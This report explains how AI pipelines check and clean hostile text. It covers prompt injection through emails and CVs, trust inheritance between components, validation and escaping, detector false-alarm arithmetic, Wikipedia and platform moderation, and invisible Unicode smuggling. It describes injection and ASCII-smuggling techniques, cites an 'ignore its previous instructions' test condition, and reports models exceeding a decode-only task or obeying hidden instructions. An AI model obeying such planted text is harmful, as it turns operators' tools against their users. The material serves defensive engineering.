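# Checking and cleaning adversarial text in AI-processing pipelines

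## Why text from AI tools needs checking, and the two kinds of check

An AI-processing pipeline is a chain of steps in which text that an AI tool wrote or stored becomes input to a later model, program or person. Companies use these pipelines to answer support mail, screen job applications and review code. An agent, a language model that can call tools and act on their results over several steps, is also a pipeline, because each tool result (what a search engine, mailbox or file reader returns) goes into the model's next step. Some of this text comes from people outside the organisation, and a few of them write it to misuse the system.

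Engineers respond by putting checks between the steps. Some checks test the form of a text, such as its length, its characters or whether it fits a template. Others judge what the text means or what its writer intends. Web programmers developed most of the vocabulary and many of the methods, and they also found a near-complete fix for one of their worst kinds of hostile input. That fix does not work on language models, so AI pipelines have to rely more on checks.

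### One email, four places to check

A shop might automate its support mailbox with two AI models. A customer writes to ask what happened to a refund. The first model reads the email and writes a three-line summary, which a program stores in the customer's record. Later, the second model fetches the record, reads the summary and drafts a reply, which a mail program sends. The shop could also let the second model issue the refund.

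Now suppose the email contains a sentence telling the model to treat the refund as approved and confirm it in the reply. This is prompt injection, which means placing text where a model will read it so that the model treats it as an instruction. The term dates from 2022. David C's *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, published by the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) in December 2025, traces the problem to how developers build prompts. They join their own instructions and untrusted content into one text, then treat the model's answer as if a firm boundary separated the two. The attack is usually called indirect prompt injection when the attacker has no access to the AI system and only writes something it will later process. The refund email is one example, and David C gives another, a CV whose hidden text tells a recruiter's screening model to approve the candidate.

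A check can stand at four points along this route.

The earliest place to check is before the first model reads the email. AWS's *GENSEC04-BP02 Sanitize and validate user inputs to foundation models*, guidance from Amazon's cloud business, recommends several checks: search the prompt for keywords, pass it through a guardrail (a separate filter around the model), ask another model whether it is safe, and cap the number of characters and tokens (the word fragments that a model processes). At this point the sender's wording is unchanged, including any odd characters, and the text clearly came from outside. The drawback is that nobody yet knows how the pipeline will use it.

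The second point for a check is just before storage, when a write-time check examines the summary rather than the email. A program can require the summary to be under 400 characters and contain no web addresses. It can also store the summary's provenance, a record of where the text came from and which steps have changed it. Mistakes at this point last because every later reader of the record receives whatever got through. When the attack targets an agent's own memory, security researchers call it memory poisoning.

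A read-time check can examine the summary again when the second model fetches it. This can be useful even though the text has not changed since storage, because the shop may have improved its rules in the meantime and now knows which task will use the text. For example, a summary that is harmless for a clerk to read may cause harm when given to a model that can issue refunds.

The last point for a check is just before the output takes effect. A program can compare the recipient's address with the one on file, strip attachments, and hold any refund above a set amount until a person approves it. This kind of check doesn't have to detect an attack, because a refund to the wrong account is wrong whatever caused it. David C wants designers to rely more on deterministic safeguards, which run without a language model and constrain what the system can do, than on keeping malicious content away from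 the model. He also passes on a rule from an exchange between two developers, Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista, that when a model processes information from some party, its privileges should drop to that party's. In the shop, a model that has just read a stranger's email could then request a refund, as the stranger could, but could not grant one.

### Why the summary is untrusted too

A summary written by the shop's own model needs checking just as a stranger's email does, because the stranger chose the words that the model condenses. If the model acts on an instruction planted in the email, the summary will contain whatever the attacker wanted there. Even if the model only reports the instruction, it may drop the words "the customer claims" and write "refund approved, confirm to customer". Either way, the record now shows the company's own software as the author. Rewriting can also remove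 odd spelling or formatting that a check on the original might have caught. Sometimes a summary leaves out the attack altogether, but the shop cannot count on that.

*Unvalidated Trust* (Schwarz, 2025) uses the term "trust inheritance" for this pattern, in which later components accept the output of earlier ones without checking it themselves. In one example, a phone app photographs a document, extracts the text by optical character recognition and passes it to a model for summary. A tampered version of the app adds a hidden command to the extracted text. The model receives the text from what looks like a trusted source and treats the command as an internal instruction. No component has verified that the text is trustworthy, and each component's logs look normal when read separately. Schwarz also notes that content in a cache, where a system keeps earlier results for reuse, can re-enter processing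 without being evaluated again.

The evidence for this thesis is thinner than the paper's size suggests. Schwarz, an independent researcher, lists 41 risk patterns and measured many of them between August and September 2025, but trust propagation between modules is one of those he marks as having no empirical benchmark. He ran all his tests in text-only sessions with no tools switched on, so none of them involved a pipeline like the shop's. The case for trust inheritance is an argument about architecture. It is fairly strong because it assumes only that a model's output depends on its input.

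One of his experiments does bear on it. He gave three models a sentence in Base64, an encoding that writes data as a string of ordinary characters, under a prompt that limited the task to decoding. In 100 runs per model, with the string presented as a riddle, the models decoded it almost every time. DeepSeek's model then went beyond the decoding task in 35 runs, OpenAI's GPT-4o in 24 and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash in 8. When the prompt presented the same string as material for code analysis, none of the three did so in 300 runs altogether. A filter that ran before the decoding would have examined only the encoded characters, so the decoded sentence needs a check of its own. The difference between the riddle and the code analysis matters at least as much for the shop. The same text was inert in one setting and effective in another, so a check at write time cannot settle what a stored text will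 do when a model reads it for some other purpose. (These are models of 2025, and the rates say little about current ones.)

Schwarz draws three design rules from this. Systems should treat decoded or transformed content as untrusted until it has been classified again, attach provenance to each segment of text, and verify text where it enters a plan, a tool call or memory. He also wants components to cryptographically sign what they pass on and reject anything unsigned. Signing would have exposed the tampered phone app if the app lacked a valid key. It would not have caught the refund email, because the summarising model would validly sign a summary that the attacker had shaped. In that case provenance is useful because it records that the summary came from an outside email, but a later step has to act on that record.

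### The cure that does not carry over

Programs send commands to databases in a language called SQL. A carelessly written program builds a command by pasting in whatever a visitor typed, so a visitor who types a fragment of SQL where the program expected a name can change what the command does. This attack, called SQL injection, has been around for nearly 30 years and at its worst lets an attacker extract or alter an entire database. Like prompt injection, it works by getting a system to treat data as instructions.

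Parameterised queries prevent this. The program first sends the database a command with a placeholder for the name, and the database determines the command's structure from that alone. The program sends the name separately, and the database treats it as a value, so nothing in the name can alter the command. This holds for every possible input, so the programmer does not need to know what an attack looks like.

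A language model has no equivalent of that first step. It receives the developer's instructions and the customer's email as a single sequence of tokens and predicts what comes next from all of it. As David C writes, "there is only ever 'next token'". The model can therefore act on text anywhere in the prompt. He concludes that developers will very possibly never be able to rule out prompt injection the way they can rule out SQL injection.

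He sees some value in partial remedies. Developers can train models to give the developers' instructions priority over anything in the data, or mark the data so that the model can tell it apart from instructions. He cites Microsoft's finding that marking makes injection harder, and says that even wrapping outside content in XML tags can help. IBM's *How to prevent prompt injection attacks* describes a related approach, structured queries, which puts instructions and data in separate parts of the prompt and relies on fine-tuning (further training) to make the model treat them differently. In initial tests, this greatly reduced some attacks, but IBM adds that others, in which several models work together to write the hostile prompt, still get through.

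A well-trained model might learn to tell instructions from data without any boundary in its architecture, much as a clerk who opens a letter demanding a refund does not usually pay it on the spot. This would lower the success rate of attacks, but it would not guarantee that inputs nobody anticipated are treated as data, as a parameterised query does. An attacker can keep trying variants until one falls outside what the training covered.

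David C therefore proposes a different comparison, the "confused deputy", which is a program with high privileges that someone with lower privileges tricks into using them on their behalf. Programmers can fix an ordinary confused deputy, but he argues that a language model is inherently confusable. He says operators should therefore reduce the likelihood of an attack and the damage it can do, and should consider not using a model where they cannot tolerate the remaining risk. He notes that SQL injection peaked around 2010, after databases had become a core part of many websites and before most of those sites had defences, and he fears the same will happen with generative AI.

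Parameterisation can still help at the fourth checkpoint. IBM notes that developers can parameterise what a model sends to other programs, even when they cannot parameterise its input. The shop can fix the refund command in advance and let the second model fill in only an order number and an amount. A hijacked model then cannot invent a new command, although it can still fill in the wrong amount.

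### Validation, sanitisation and escaping

Validation means testing a text against a rule and accepting or rejecting it unchanged. The UK Department for Education's *Processing User Input (input validation and sanitisation)*, a standard for the department's own software, says applications should accept only values that look exactly as expected and drop everything else. Sanitisation means removing, replacing or escaping parts of a text so that it is safe for the next step.

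Escaping sanitises text without losing any of it. It rewrites characters that have a special meaning for the next program, so that the program displays them instead of acting on them. For example, a less-than sign opens a formatting tag on a web page, so escaping replaces it with a code that the browser displays as a less-than sign. Escaping is needed because messages between programs mix data with control information, and unencoded special characters in the data can cause the receiving program to treat data as control information, according to STIG Viewer (2022), a site that carries US government security requirements.

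Rejecting the refund email loses a customer's message, and cutting out suspicious sentences may change what the customer was asking. Escaping protects the web page where a clerk reads the summary but does little for the model, since an instruction in plain English has no special characters to escape. Even on the web, the simpler techniques fail when a site lets users format their posts in HTML, because escaping would ruin the formatting and HTML is too complex for pattern-matching rules. For such posts, *C5* (2018), a guideline from the Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit that writes security advice for developers, prescribes a library that parses and cleans the HTML.

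*Validate All Inputs*, a checklist in OWASP's developer guide, tells programmers to convert input to a common character set before validating it, and recommends canonicalisation (converting equivalent spellings to one standard form) to counter obfuscation. Without these steps, a rule written for one spelling would miss the others. Programmers then check the input's type, range and length, and reject it if any check fails.

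The location of the check also matters. GitHub (2022) notes that an attacker can always bypass a check in the user's own browser, so security depends on the check that runs on the server. Relying on the prompt for security is a similar mistake in AI pipelines. The AWS page offers a prompt template with a line telling the model to maintain ethical behaviour regardless of any instructions in the user input that follows. This line may well help, but it is in the same sequence as the attack, so both influence the model's output, whereas the attacker's text can't change a length limit set in the surrounding program.

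### Form and meaning

OWASP says applications should check that data is syntactically valid, then that it is semantically valid. Syntactic validity means that the data has the expected form. For a four-digit account ID, the program checks that the input is exactly four characters long and contains only digits. Semantic validity means that the value makes sense for the application, as when a start date must fall before an end date. MITRE, the non-profit that maintains a public catalogue of software weaknesses, gives the example of "boat", which passes a rule that allows only letters and digits but is wrong in a field that expects a colour.

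A program can apply all of these rules exactly, including the semantic ones. Text that a language model will read needs a broader definition of "semantic". In this report, a semantic check is a judgement of what a text says or is meant to achieve, made by a classifier (a model trained to sort texts into categories), a language model or a person. A syntactic check applies a rule about form, such as length, permitted characters, a fixed schema or uniqueness within a collection, and needs no judgement of meaning. OWASP's date comparison falls between the two because it concerns meaning but needs no judgement. In practice it works like a syntactic check.

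The sentence "please confirm that my refund has been approved" shows why both kinds of check exist. It is short, uses ordinary characters and breaks no format rule. It could be a worried customer's question or an attacker's instruction to the second model. Syntactic checks cannot distinguish the two because they only test form. A semantic check can use the rest of the email and the state of the account to try to tell which it is, but it will sometimes be wrong in either direction. However, syntactic checks give the same result every time, take almost no compute, and let the engineer state exactly what can get through.

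Rules on form can be allowlists, which accept only what they name, or denylists, which reject what they name and accept everything else. OWASP's sample allowlist for usernames permits 3 to 16 characters, which must be lowercase letters, digits or underscores. Its sample denylist blocks one exact spelling of the HTML tag that starts a script, so changing the letter case defeats it. OWASP and MITRE agree that denylists are useful for spotting obvious attacks but unsafe to depend on alone. Free text is harder to check because nobody can list every acceptable customer email, and David C warns against relying on a denylist of suspicious phrases because an attacker has endless ways to rephrase. At the second checkpoint, the shop can require the first model to output an order number and a category from a fixed list instead of prose, and check both with an allowlist. An attacker may still get the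 model to choose the wrong category.

OWASP warns in its validation guideline that valid input can still be dangerous, and that validation should not be the primary defence against SQL injection or similar attacks. Web programmers could treat validation as a secondary defence because they had parameterised queries and escaping as the primary one, but no equivalent primary defence exists for text that goes into a model's prompt.

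### A good detector with mostly false alarms

Semantic checks make mistakes, and anyone who installs one needs to know how often. The commonly quoted figures are recall, the share of hostile texts that a check catches, and the false-positive rate, the share of harmless texts that it wrongly flags. These figures are misleading when attacks are rare. The person reading the alerts experiences the check's precision, which is the share of flagged texts that are hostile.

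Suppose the shop's parent company processes 1,000,000 texts, of which 100 are hostile, with a detector that has a recall of 95% and a false-positive rate of 1%. The detector catches 95 of the 100 hostile texts and misses 5. Of the 999,900 harmless texts it flags 1%, which is 9,999. That makes 10,094 flagged texts, 95 of them hostile, for a precision of 0.94%. More than 99 alerts in every 100 are false. In general, with recall $r$, false-positive rate $f$ and a hostile share $p$,

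$$\text{precision} = \frac{r\,p}{r\,p + f\,(1-p)}$$

Better recall barely improves precision, because attacks are so rare that false alarms far outnumber them. A detector that caught all 100 would still have a precision of only 0.99%. For even half of the alerts to be genuine, the false-positive rate would have to fall from 1% to about 0.0095%, or roughly one harmless text in 10,500. On a test set of 500 hostile and 500 harmless texts, the original detector would flag 475 hostile texts and 5 harmless ones, for a precision of 99%. Precision measured on a balanced test set is therefore a very poor guide to precision on the company's own mailbox, where the same detector reaches only 0.94%.

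How much the false alarms matter depends on what happens to flagged emails. If the company deletes them, it loses 9,999 legitimate messages to stop 95 malicious ones. If a person spends one minute on each, the review takes about 168 hours. If they go to a model that can draft replies but not issue refunds, the false alarms do little harm, and a detector with poor precision may still be worth running.

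Putting the same detector at all four checkpoints would not give four times the protection. Later checks reduce the 5 missed attacks only if they fail on different texts from the first, which is a reason to use different kinds of check at different points. Repeated checks can also add false alarms. If each checkpoint wrongly flags 1% of harmless emails, between 1% and 4% will be flagged at least once, depending on how far the errors overlap. The 95% figure also depends on the attacks used to measure it. AWS advises customers to test a guardrail against a curated list of simulated attacks and refine it until it mitigates them. A guardrail tuned this way has a known recall on that list, but its recall may be much lower against an adaptive attack, which someone designs with knowledge of the defence. The calculation above would then understate the number of missed attacks.

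## Content moderation: Wikipedia's edit filters and the large platforms

Content moderation means deciding which user posts a website should keep, hide or remove. Websites were using both kinds of check for this, against people trying to get past them, long before anyone chained language models together. Wikipedia is the easiest case to study because its volunteers, who write the rules, publish most of them along with the error rates they will accept. The large social media platforms handle far more material and disclose much less, although EU law now requires them to publish some figures.

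### Edit filters

Wikipedia's software, MediaWiki, has an extension called AbuseFilter that tests each edit against a set of rules before saving it. Volunteers write these rules, known on Wikipedia as edit filters, in a small purpose-built language. According to Wikipedia's *Edit filter/Documentation*, a rule can measure the length of a text, count how often a phrase occurs, calculate the share of characters that are neither letters nor digits, and collapse repeated characters. It can also search for text that matches a regular expression, which is a formula describing a pattern of characters.

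An edit filter on the wiki of Khronos, an industry consortium that maintains graphics standards, looks for edits that remove more than 5,000 bytes from an article, have a summary shorter than 60 characters, and come from an account that is not yet "autoconfirmed" (a status that accounts gain automatically after some time and a few edits), among other conditions. Each condition alone would flag a lot of good work, because experienced editors often cut long passages and newcomers often write short summaries. According to the filter's notes, a gap between this filter and a neighbouring one had let vandals cut an article down to exactly 50 bytes without triggering either. Gaps in syntactic rules tend to be this precise, and they stay open until someone notices, after which an engineer can close them completely.

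The filter language also has a function for canonicalisation, which OWASP recommends before any matching. It maps look-alike characters to one form, so that thirteen variants of the letter E, including accented ones and the digit 3, all become a plain capital E. The function depends on a second extension. On a wiki without that extension, it returns the text unchanged, so a filter written to catch disguised words would still run but miss them.

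A match does not have to block the edit. According to MediaWiki's *Extension:AbuseFilter/Actions*, logging and tagging leave the edit alone and only make it easier to find. A warning tells the editor what looks wrong and lets them change the edit, abandon it or save it anyway. "Disallow" stops the edit from being saved. Throttling at first only adds to a hidden counter, and the filter's other responses begin once an editor has matched too often within a set time. Administrators of the British Geological Survey's wiki match the response to the offence. On the list in BGS Earthwise's *Abuse filter management*, stray toolbar markup gets a tag, unexplained removal of sourced content gets a warning, and link spam gets a throttle, a warning and a tag together. A note there, dated 2014, records that an editor added a warning to a log-only rule after seeing that it triggered only on large removals.

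Throttling works only if the software can distinguish one editor from another. Wikipedia's *Edit filter/Traps and pitfalls* warns that all logged-out editors share the user number 0, so a throttle that counts by user number groups them all together and may penalize one for another's actions. Counting by IP address alone causes the same problem for account holders who share a connection. The page advises counting by both user number and IP address.

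AbuseFilter also has limits that protect the wiki from its own filters. One caps the percentage of actions that any one filter may affect, in case somebody writes a bad rule, and another limits the software to evaluating 2,000 conditions. The time some regular expressions take can grow exponentially with the size of the edit, and an attacker could exploit that to stall the checker. The Wikimedia Foundation, the non-profit that hosts Wikipedia, therefore runs regular expressions in a separate environment with limited resources.

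How well a filter works depends heavily on how narrow its target is. *Abuse filter*, on the media library Wikimedia Commons, gives the example of a rule that stops 70% of page-renaming vandalism with two or three false positives a year. This is an easy case because few legitimate edits look like that kind of vandalism.

### ClueBot NG and its false-positive ceiling

Edit filters catch only what somebody has thought to describe. ClueBot NG, a bot that has run on Wikipedia since 2010, instead uses a neural network that its developers trained on edits people had sorted into vandalism and good edits. The network scores how likely each new edit is to be vandalism. When the score passes a threshold, the bot reverts the page to its previous version, usually within seconds.

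To set the threshold, the developers choose the highest false-positive rate that editors will tolerate, then run the network over labeled edits that it did not see in training. If the limit is 0.25% and the set contains 100,000 good edits, the threshold is the lowest score that no more than 250 of those good edits exceed. The bot's recall is the share of vandalism in the set that scores above this threshold. The developers can raise recall only by accepting more false positives or building a better model.

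During the bot's trial in November 2010, the false-positive ceiling was 0.25% and the bot removed over half of all vandalism. In the approval discussion, Wikipedia's *Bots/Requests for approval/ClueBot NG/Trial 2* (2010), another editor posted good-faith edits that the bot had wrongly reverted. Crispy1989, one of the developers, replied that people generally accepted a rate of 0.25%, and that most of the wrongly reverted edits were poor ones that shared traits with vandalism. He expected the remaining, stranger mistakes to almost disappear as the training data grew. By early 2016 the maintainers had settled on a ceiling of 0.1% and claimed to catch 40% of vandalism, so the lower error rate came with a loss of recall.

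If one edit in twenty is vandalism, the precision formula implies that almost 9% of the bot's reverts are wrong at the 2010 setting and between 4% and 5% at the later one. Wikipedia can tolerate these errors because anyone can undo a revert with a click, and it can tolerate missing 60% of the vandalism because people look at the remaining edits.

### Patrollers, appeals and machine-written pages

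Volunteers called patrollers read recent edits, and software helps them decide where to look. ORES, a scoring service that the Wikimedia Foundation launched in 2015, also offered thresholds for this job. According to one Wikimedia Foundation model description, a threshold of about 0.15 on the English Wikipedia filters out 74% of all edits but keeps 91% of the damaging ones for patrollers to review. This threshold would be far too low for a bot that acts alone, because it also selects edits that the model considers probably fine.

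Patrollers make mistakes too, and the Wikimedia Foundation looked for a way to count them when it was planning Automoderator, a tool that reverts bad edits automatically. Staff set a target of 90% precision for the tool and proposed, as a baseline, measuring how often one patroller's revert of vandalism is undone by another. In another planning note, the foundation proposed the same test for an existing bot, counting reverts undone by someone other than the original editor, and expected a figure of about 1% for Automoderator. The method takes little effort and needs no labelled data. It probably underestimates errors, since a newcomer whose good edit is reverted may leave, and nobody else may check the revert.

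Wikipedia has a page where editors can report false positives from edit filters. Volunteers there review the blocked edit, make it on the editor's behalf if it was sound, and pass on problems with the rule. ClueBot NG has its own form for reporting false positives.

Since 2022 patrollers have also had to deal with pages that a chatbot wrote and nobody checked. Deleting an article normally takes a seven-day discussion, and one editor worried in 404 Media's *Wikipedia Editors Adopt 'Speedy Deletion' Policy for AI Slop Articles* that anyone with a chatbot could add pages much faster than volunteers could remove them. In August 2025 English Wikipedia let administrators delete such pages without the discussion. heise online's *Wikipedia responds to AI flood with new rapid deletion policy* describes two grounds for deletion. One is a phrase that a chatbot addresses to its user, such as an announcement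 that the requested article follows. The other is obviously false citations, either to books that do not exist or to irrelevant works, such as a paper on beetles in an article about computer science.

This rule targets pages that nobody read before submitting, for which leftover chatbot phrases and invented books are good evidence. Editors can therefore apply it without determining whether a machine wrote the text, a question they had never managed to settle. The phrase test is a syntactic check that a program could run, but the beetle test needs someone to understand both documents. Ilyas Lebleu, who helped found the volunteer project that cleans up AI text, called the rule a "band-aid" for the most obvious cases. A careful user can remove both signs before submitting.

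In March 2026 the English Wikipedia community went further and banned language models from generating or rewriting article text, except for copyediting one's own writing and translating from other language editions. Under Wikipedia's *Presumptive removal of AI-generated content*, once editors establish that someone has a history of AI use, they may revert a whole series of that person's edits without reviewing each one, as long as the edits fit the timing and pattern of those already identified. Anyone may restore the material, but must first check all of it against its sources and take responsibility for it.

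### The large platforms

Facebook, TikTok and YouTube combine similar parts in a different order. Hash matching uses the fewest resources. A hash is a short code that a program computes from a file. Ordinary hashes change completely if a single pixel does, so for images platforms use perceptual hashes, such as those from Microsoft's PhotoDNA, which stay similar when someone resizes or recompresses the picture. The platform compares each upload with a database of hashes of material that people have already judged illegal, especially images of child sexual abuse. Nobody has to review the picture again, and errors are rare. However, hash matching can't find new material, and it works less well for text because people can reword a sentence in seconds.

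Word lists work on new text, but they do not take context into account. In 1996 the internet provider AOL stopped residents of the English town of Scunthorpe from opening accounts because the town's name contains an obscenity. Matching only whole words solves that case, but it does not help with words that have both innocent and offensive senses, or with people who quote abuse they received in order to report it.

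For everything else, platforms train classifiers, typically with two thresholds each. Software removes posts that score above the upper threshold and leaves up those below the lower one, while human reviewers check the posts in between. Wikipedia does something similar with ClueBot NG and the patrollers' filter, though these use separate models. A platform can set the upper threshold to keep false positives under a chosen limit, as ClueBot's developers do. The lower threshold depends largely on staffing. If reviewers can read 10,000 posts a day, the platform can lower it until about 10,000 posts a day fall between the two thresholds. Harmful posts that score below it stay up unless a user reports them.

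Users can then appeal. According to the European Commission, users have contested 165 million moderation decisions through the platforms' own complaint systems since the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) took effect, and platforms reversed 30% of them, or nearly 50 million. The 30% rate doesn't apply to all moderation decisions, because people mostly contest decisions they think are wrong, and most decisions draw no complaint. But the reversals do show that many mistakes got past any earlier checks.

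The DSA also lets users take a dispute to an independent body. *Two Years of the Digital Services Act* (Pingen, 2026) reports that these bodies reviewed more than 1,800 cases involving major platforms and overturned the platform's decision in 52% of the disputes they resolved. One of them, Appeals Centre Europe in Dublin, accepts complaints about posts that a platform left up as well as posts and accounts that it removed, according to its *Transparency Report* (2026). It received more than 24,000 disputes in the year to March 2026 (Davies, 2026). Courthouse News reports that it found platforms had left hateful posts up and deleted legitimate ones. The 52% comes from an even more selected group of cases than the 30%, so comparing the two does not show that independent reviewers are stricter than the platforms' own.

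Platforms must also publish indicators of how accurate their automated tools are. Platforms measure this themselves, and 99% of their moderation decisions in the first half of 2025 enforced their own terms, so "accurate" mostly means consistent with a company's rules. Companies should become easier to compare once they report in a common format, and the first such reports were due at the end of February 2026 (European Commission, *Harmonised transparency reports under the DSA bring enhanced clarity on content moderation*, 2026).

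### Disguised words and the end of Perspective

People who know that software scans their posts misspell words or agree on substitutes for them. Adding a substitute to a word list works for a while, but the substitute usually has an ordinary meaning too, so each addition brings new false positives.

Small changes to a text can also fool classifiers. In 2017 Google and its sister unit Jigsaw opened Perspective, a service that scores how likely readers are to find a comment toxic. Its training data included hundreds of thousands of comments from Wikipedia's discussion pages. Within weeks, researchers at the University of Washington showed that small changes could sharply lower a comment's score while leaving it perfectly readable. They also found that a comment denying an insult scored nearly as high as one making it. These results apply only to the 2017 system. Jigsaw later moved to a model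 that processes text character by character, partly to cope with disguised words. It has since announced that it will shut Perspective down after 2026, so sites that built on it will need a replacement.

### Models that read the policy

A trained classifier learns its policy from labelled examples, so a platform that changes its definition of harassment needs new examples and another round of training. In October 2025 OpenAI released gpt-oss-safeguard, a pair of open-weight models (anyone can download and run them) that take a written policy from the operator along with the text to judge. The model reasons through the policy and returns a verdict with an explanation, and the operator can change a rule by editing the policy. A reviewer can see which clause the explanation cites, although that clause may not be what actually produced the verdict.

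In OpenAI's evaluation, each model received several policies at once, and an answer counted only if it was right on all of them. The larger safeguard model scored about 46%, slightly ahead of the general-purpose GPT-5 at about 43%. This scoring is harsh and newer models probably do better, but the problem is far from solved. OpenAI also acknowledged that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good examples can still beat the safeguard model on a complex risk, and that reasoning over every post is slow and expensive. Its own systems follow the two-threshold arrangement, with small, fast classifiers running first and a reasoning model reviewing only what they flag.

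### What carries over to pipelines between machines

The shop can apply much of this engineering to its mailbox with little change. It can run a new rule in log-only mode for a few weeks and read the matches before letting the rule block anything. It can cap the share of emails that any one rule may block, so that a typo in a pattern doesn't halt customer service overnight. It can set a detector's threshold to keep false positives on its own mail below a chosen limit, and send emails with uncertain, mid-range scores to a model that cannot issue refunds. The shop can also adapt presumptive removal. If it learns that a sender planted instructions, it can withdraw every stored summary of that sender's emails, provided it recorded the source of each summary.

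Throttling can also be used in AI pipelines, but Wikipedia's problem with it recurs. When twenty agents share one service account, a counter on that account treats them all as one user, much as a counter based on user ID groups all logged-out editors together because they share the ID 0. The counter has to track the original sender.

Wikipedia's warnings transfer badly to AI pipelines. On Wikipedia, a warning lets a well-meaning editor correct a mistake. If a program tells the first model why it refused a summary, the model can fix a fault such as a missing field, but a hijacked model gets a hint for its next attempt. The shop can reasonably return errors about format without explaining why a semantic check refused something.

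Moderation and injection screening define "harmful" differently. A moderator checks whether a text would hurt the people who read it, while the shop needs to know what the text would make the second model do. Even an excellent toxicity classifier would therefore make mistakes if reused as an injection detector. It would pass a polite request to confirm that a refund has been approved, because the request breaks no policy on hate, threats or spam, and it would flag an obscene rant about a late parcel that is safe to summarise.

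Moderation classifiers learn from labels that people assign by reading posts, which works because the labellers resemble the people the posts might hurt. People are poor at predicting how a model will respond to a text, so labels for prompt injection have to come at least partly from running the text through a model and observing the result. A moderation model that follows a written policy is easier to adapt to detecting injection, because the operator can write a policy about instructions addressed to software. But it is also a language model reading hostile text, so David C's argument that such models are inherently confusable applies to it as much as to the model it protects. If it has no tools and can return only a verdict, an attack on it can at most cause a wrong verdict.

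Moderators can also correct mistakes afterward, which is often impossible in a pipeline. Wikipedia stores every version of every page, so vandalism that survives for ten minutes does little harm, and a bot that catches 40% of it saves a lot of work. But when a shop's pipeline pays a fraudulent refund, the money is hard to recover. Vandals are also numerous and mostly careless, whereas someone who wants a fraudulent refund can try forty wordings and needs only one to succeed. The shop can gain some of Wikipedia's advantage by holding an output for an hour before it takes effect, if its customers will wait.

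Finally, a pipeline has no one to report its mistakes. On a platform, reversal rates, false-positive reports and appeals all depend on people noticing that their posts are gone, and readers report much of the abuse that software misses. When a pipeline's check discards a search result, the agent carries on without it and perhaps gives a slightly worse answer. A successful injection may appear in the log as a normal refund. The shop therefore has to look for both kinds of error by having someone read a random sample of what its checks blocked and another of what they let through.

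## Invisible Unicode characters

Some Unicode characters are invisible on a screen, but a model may still read them. AI pipelines therefore need to remove them before the model processes the text, much as Wikipedia's edit filters convert look-alike letters to one form before searching a text. Removing invisible characters takes a few lines of code and works almost perfectly if the engineer gets some details right.

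### Letters with invisible twins

Unicode, the standard that nearly all software uses for text, gives every character a number called a code point. Engineers write code points in hexadecimal (base 16) after "U+", so capital H is U+0048. ASCII, a 128-character set that includes English letters, digits and punctuation, occupies the first 128 code points. The Tags block, from U+E0000 to U+E007F, contains a copy of the printable ASCII characters. Adding E0000 to a printable ASCII character's code point gives the code point of its copy, so the copy of H is U+E0048.

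Unicode added the Tags block in 2001 so that software could mark the language of a text without changing its appearance. It no longer recommends this use, and the characters are now mainly used to build a few flag emoji. Software that does not support them shows nothing in their place and leaves the neighbouring characters unaffected, according to the Unicode Consortium's *Unicode Emoji* (2026). A sentence written entirely in tag characters is therefore invisible in such software.

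Invisible characters still reach the model because the pipeline passes the text's code points to a tokeniser, the program that cuts text into tokens. Many tokenisers break a rare character into the bytes that store it. The invisible twin of A is stored as the bytes F3 A0 81 81 and that of H as F3 A0 81 88, so their last bytes are 7 apart, as A and H are in the alphabet. Because the pattern is regular, a model can learn it from a modest number of examples, or work it out. Security researchers call hiding text in this way ASCII smuggling. garak's *Ascii Smuggling*, a page from the documentation of a tool for testing models, notes that some models decode such text easily and others do not.

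Viktor Markopoulos, a researcher at the security company FireTail, showed the effect on Google's assistant Gemini. In *ASCII Smuggling in Google Gemini*, published under the name vict0ni, he describes sending a calendar invitation with the visible title "Meeting." Gemini read the title to the recipient as "Meeting. It is optional." He could also change the organiser's name and the meeting link that Gemini reported. The recipient did not have to accept the invitation first.

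The shop has to clean the email before the first model reads it, because a summary would repeat the invisible sentence in ordinary letters.

### What the vendors do

In September 2025 FireTail compared six assistants. Cybersecurity News reported that ChatGPT, Microsoft's Copilot and Claude appeared to remove tag characters, while Gemini, Grok and DeepSeek did not. FireTail reported the problem to Google on 18 September and received a "no action" reply. According to Android Authority's *Google says it won't fix Gemini security flaw* (2025), Google considered this social engineering, in which an attacker deceives a person rather than breaking the software, and said responsibility lies with the user.

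Google is much better placed than the user to remove the invisible characters, because Gemini is the only part of the system that reads the altered title. Users normally resist social engineering by looking carefully at what they received, and here the calendar shows them nothing wrong. Google is right that the false meeting details do no harm until somebody acts on them, but this argument is even weaker when an agent acts on the text without asking anyone.

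FireTail (2026) ran a related test in January, this time hiding the text in emoji. The technique worked on Gemini, and on Grok at the second attempt, but failed on ChatGPT, Claude, DeepSeek and Meta's assistant. DeepSeek's better result doesn't show that it had fixed the earlier problem, because the test used a different technique. Google does not appear to have announced a change of position since. The vendors have replaced many of the models tested, so neither comparison reliably shows how an assistant behaves today.

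Results for a chat app also may not apply to the same company's API, the interface through which a developer's program calls a model. *Sneaky Bits*, a post on the security research blog Embrace The Red, mentions that a few vendors fixed the problem at the API level. Other vendors' APIs may not filter out invisible characters, and an experiment published in March 2026 suggests that Anthropic's did not.

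### The Reverse CAPTCHA experiment

A CAPTCHA is a puzzle that people can solve and machines cannot. *Reverse CAPTCHA* (Graves, 2026) presents the opposite, a test that only machines can pass. It uses 30 trivia questions, each containing a hidden instruction to reply with a wrong word. A response counted as compliance if it contained the hidden word and not the correct answer.

Graves hid instructions in two encodings. One used tag characters, and the other spelled out each letter as eight binary digits, with one zero-width character for 0 and another for 1. He also varied the hints he gave the model. With no hint, it received only the question. A partial hint in the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions) named the code points and mentioned a hidden instruction, and a full hint explained how to decode it. In a fourth condition, the model got the full hint and the hidden text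 included an instruction to ignore its previous instructions. Five models from OpenAI and Anthropic answered with and without a tool for running Python code, producing 8,308 responses.

| Model | Compliance without tools | Compliance with Python |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 16.9% | 71.2% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 6.7% | 51.1% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.8% | 49.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.1% | 20.6% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.1% | 1.6% |

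Code execution matters so much because it turns decoding into simple arithmetic. A model that can't reliably read tag characters can write a short program that subtracts E0000 from each one. (The paper also gives a lower set of figures that it labels as results with tools, such as 25.0% for Haiku 4.5. These are close to the averages of the two columns above, so the label is probably a mistake.)

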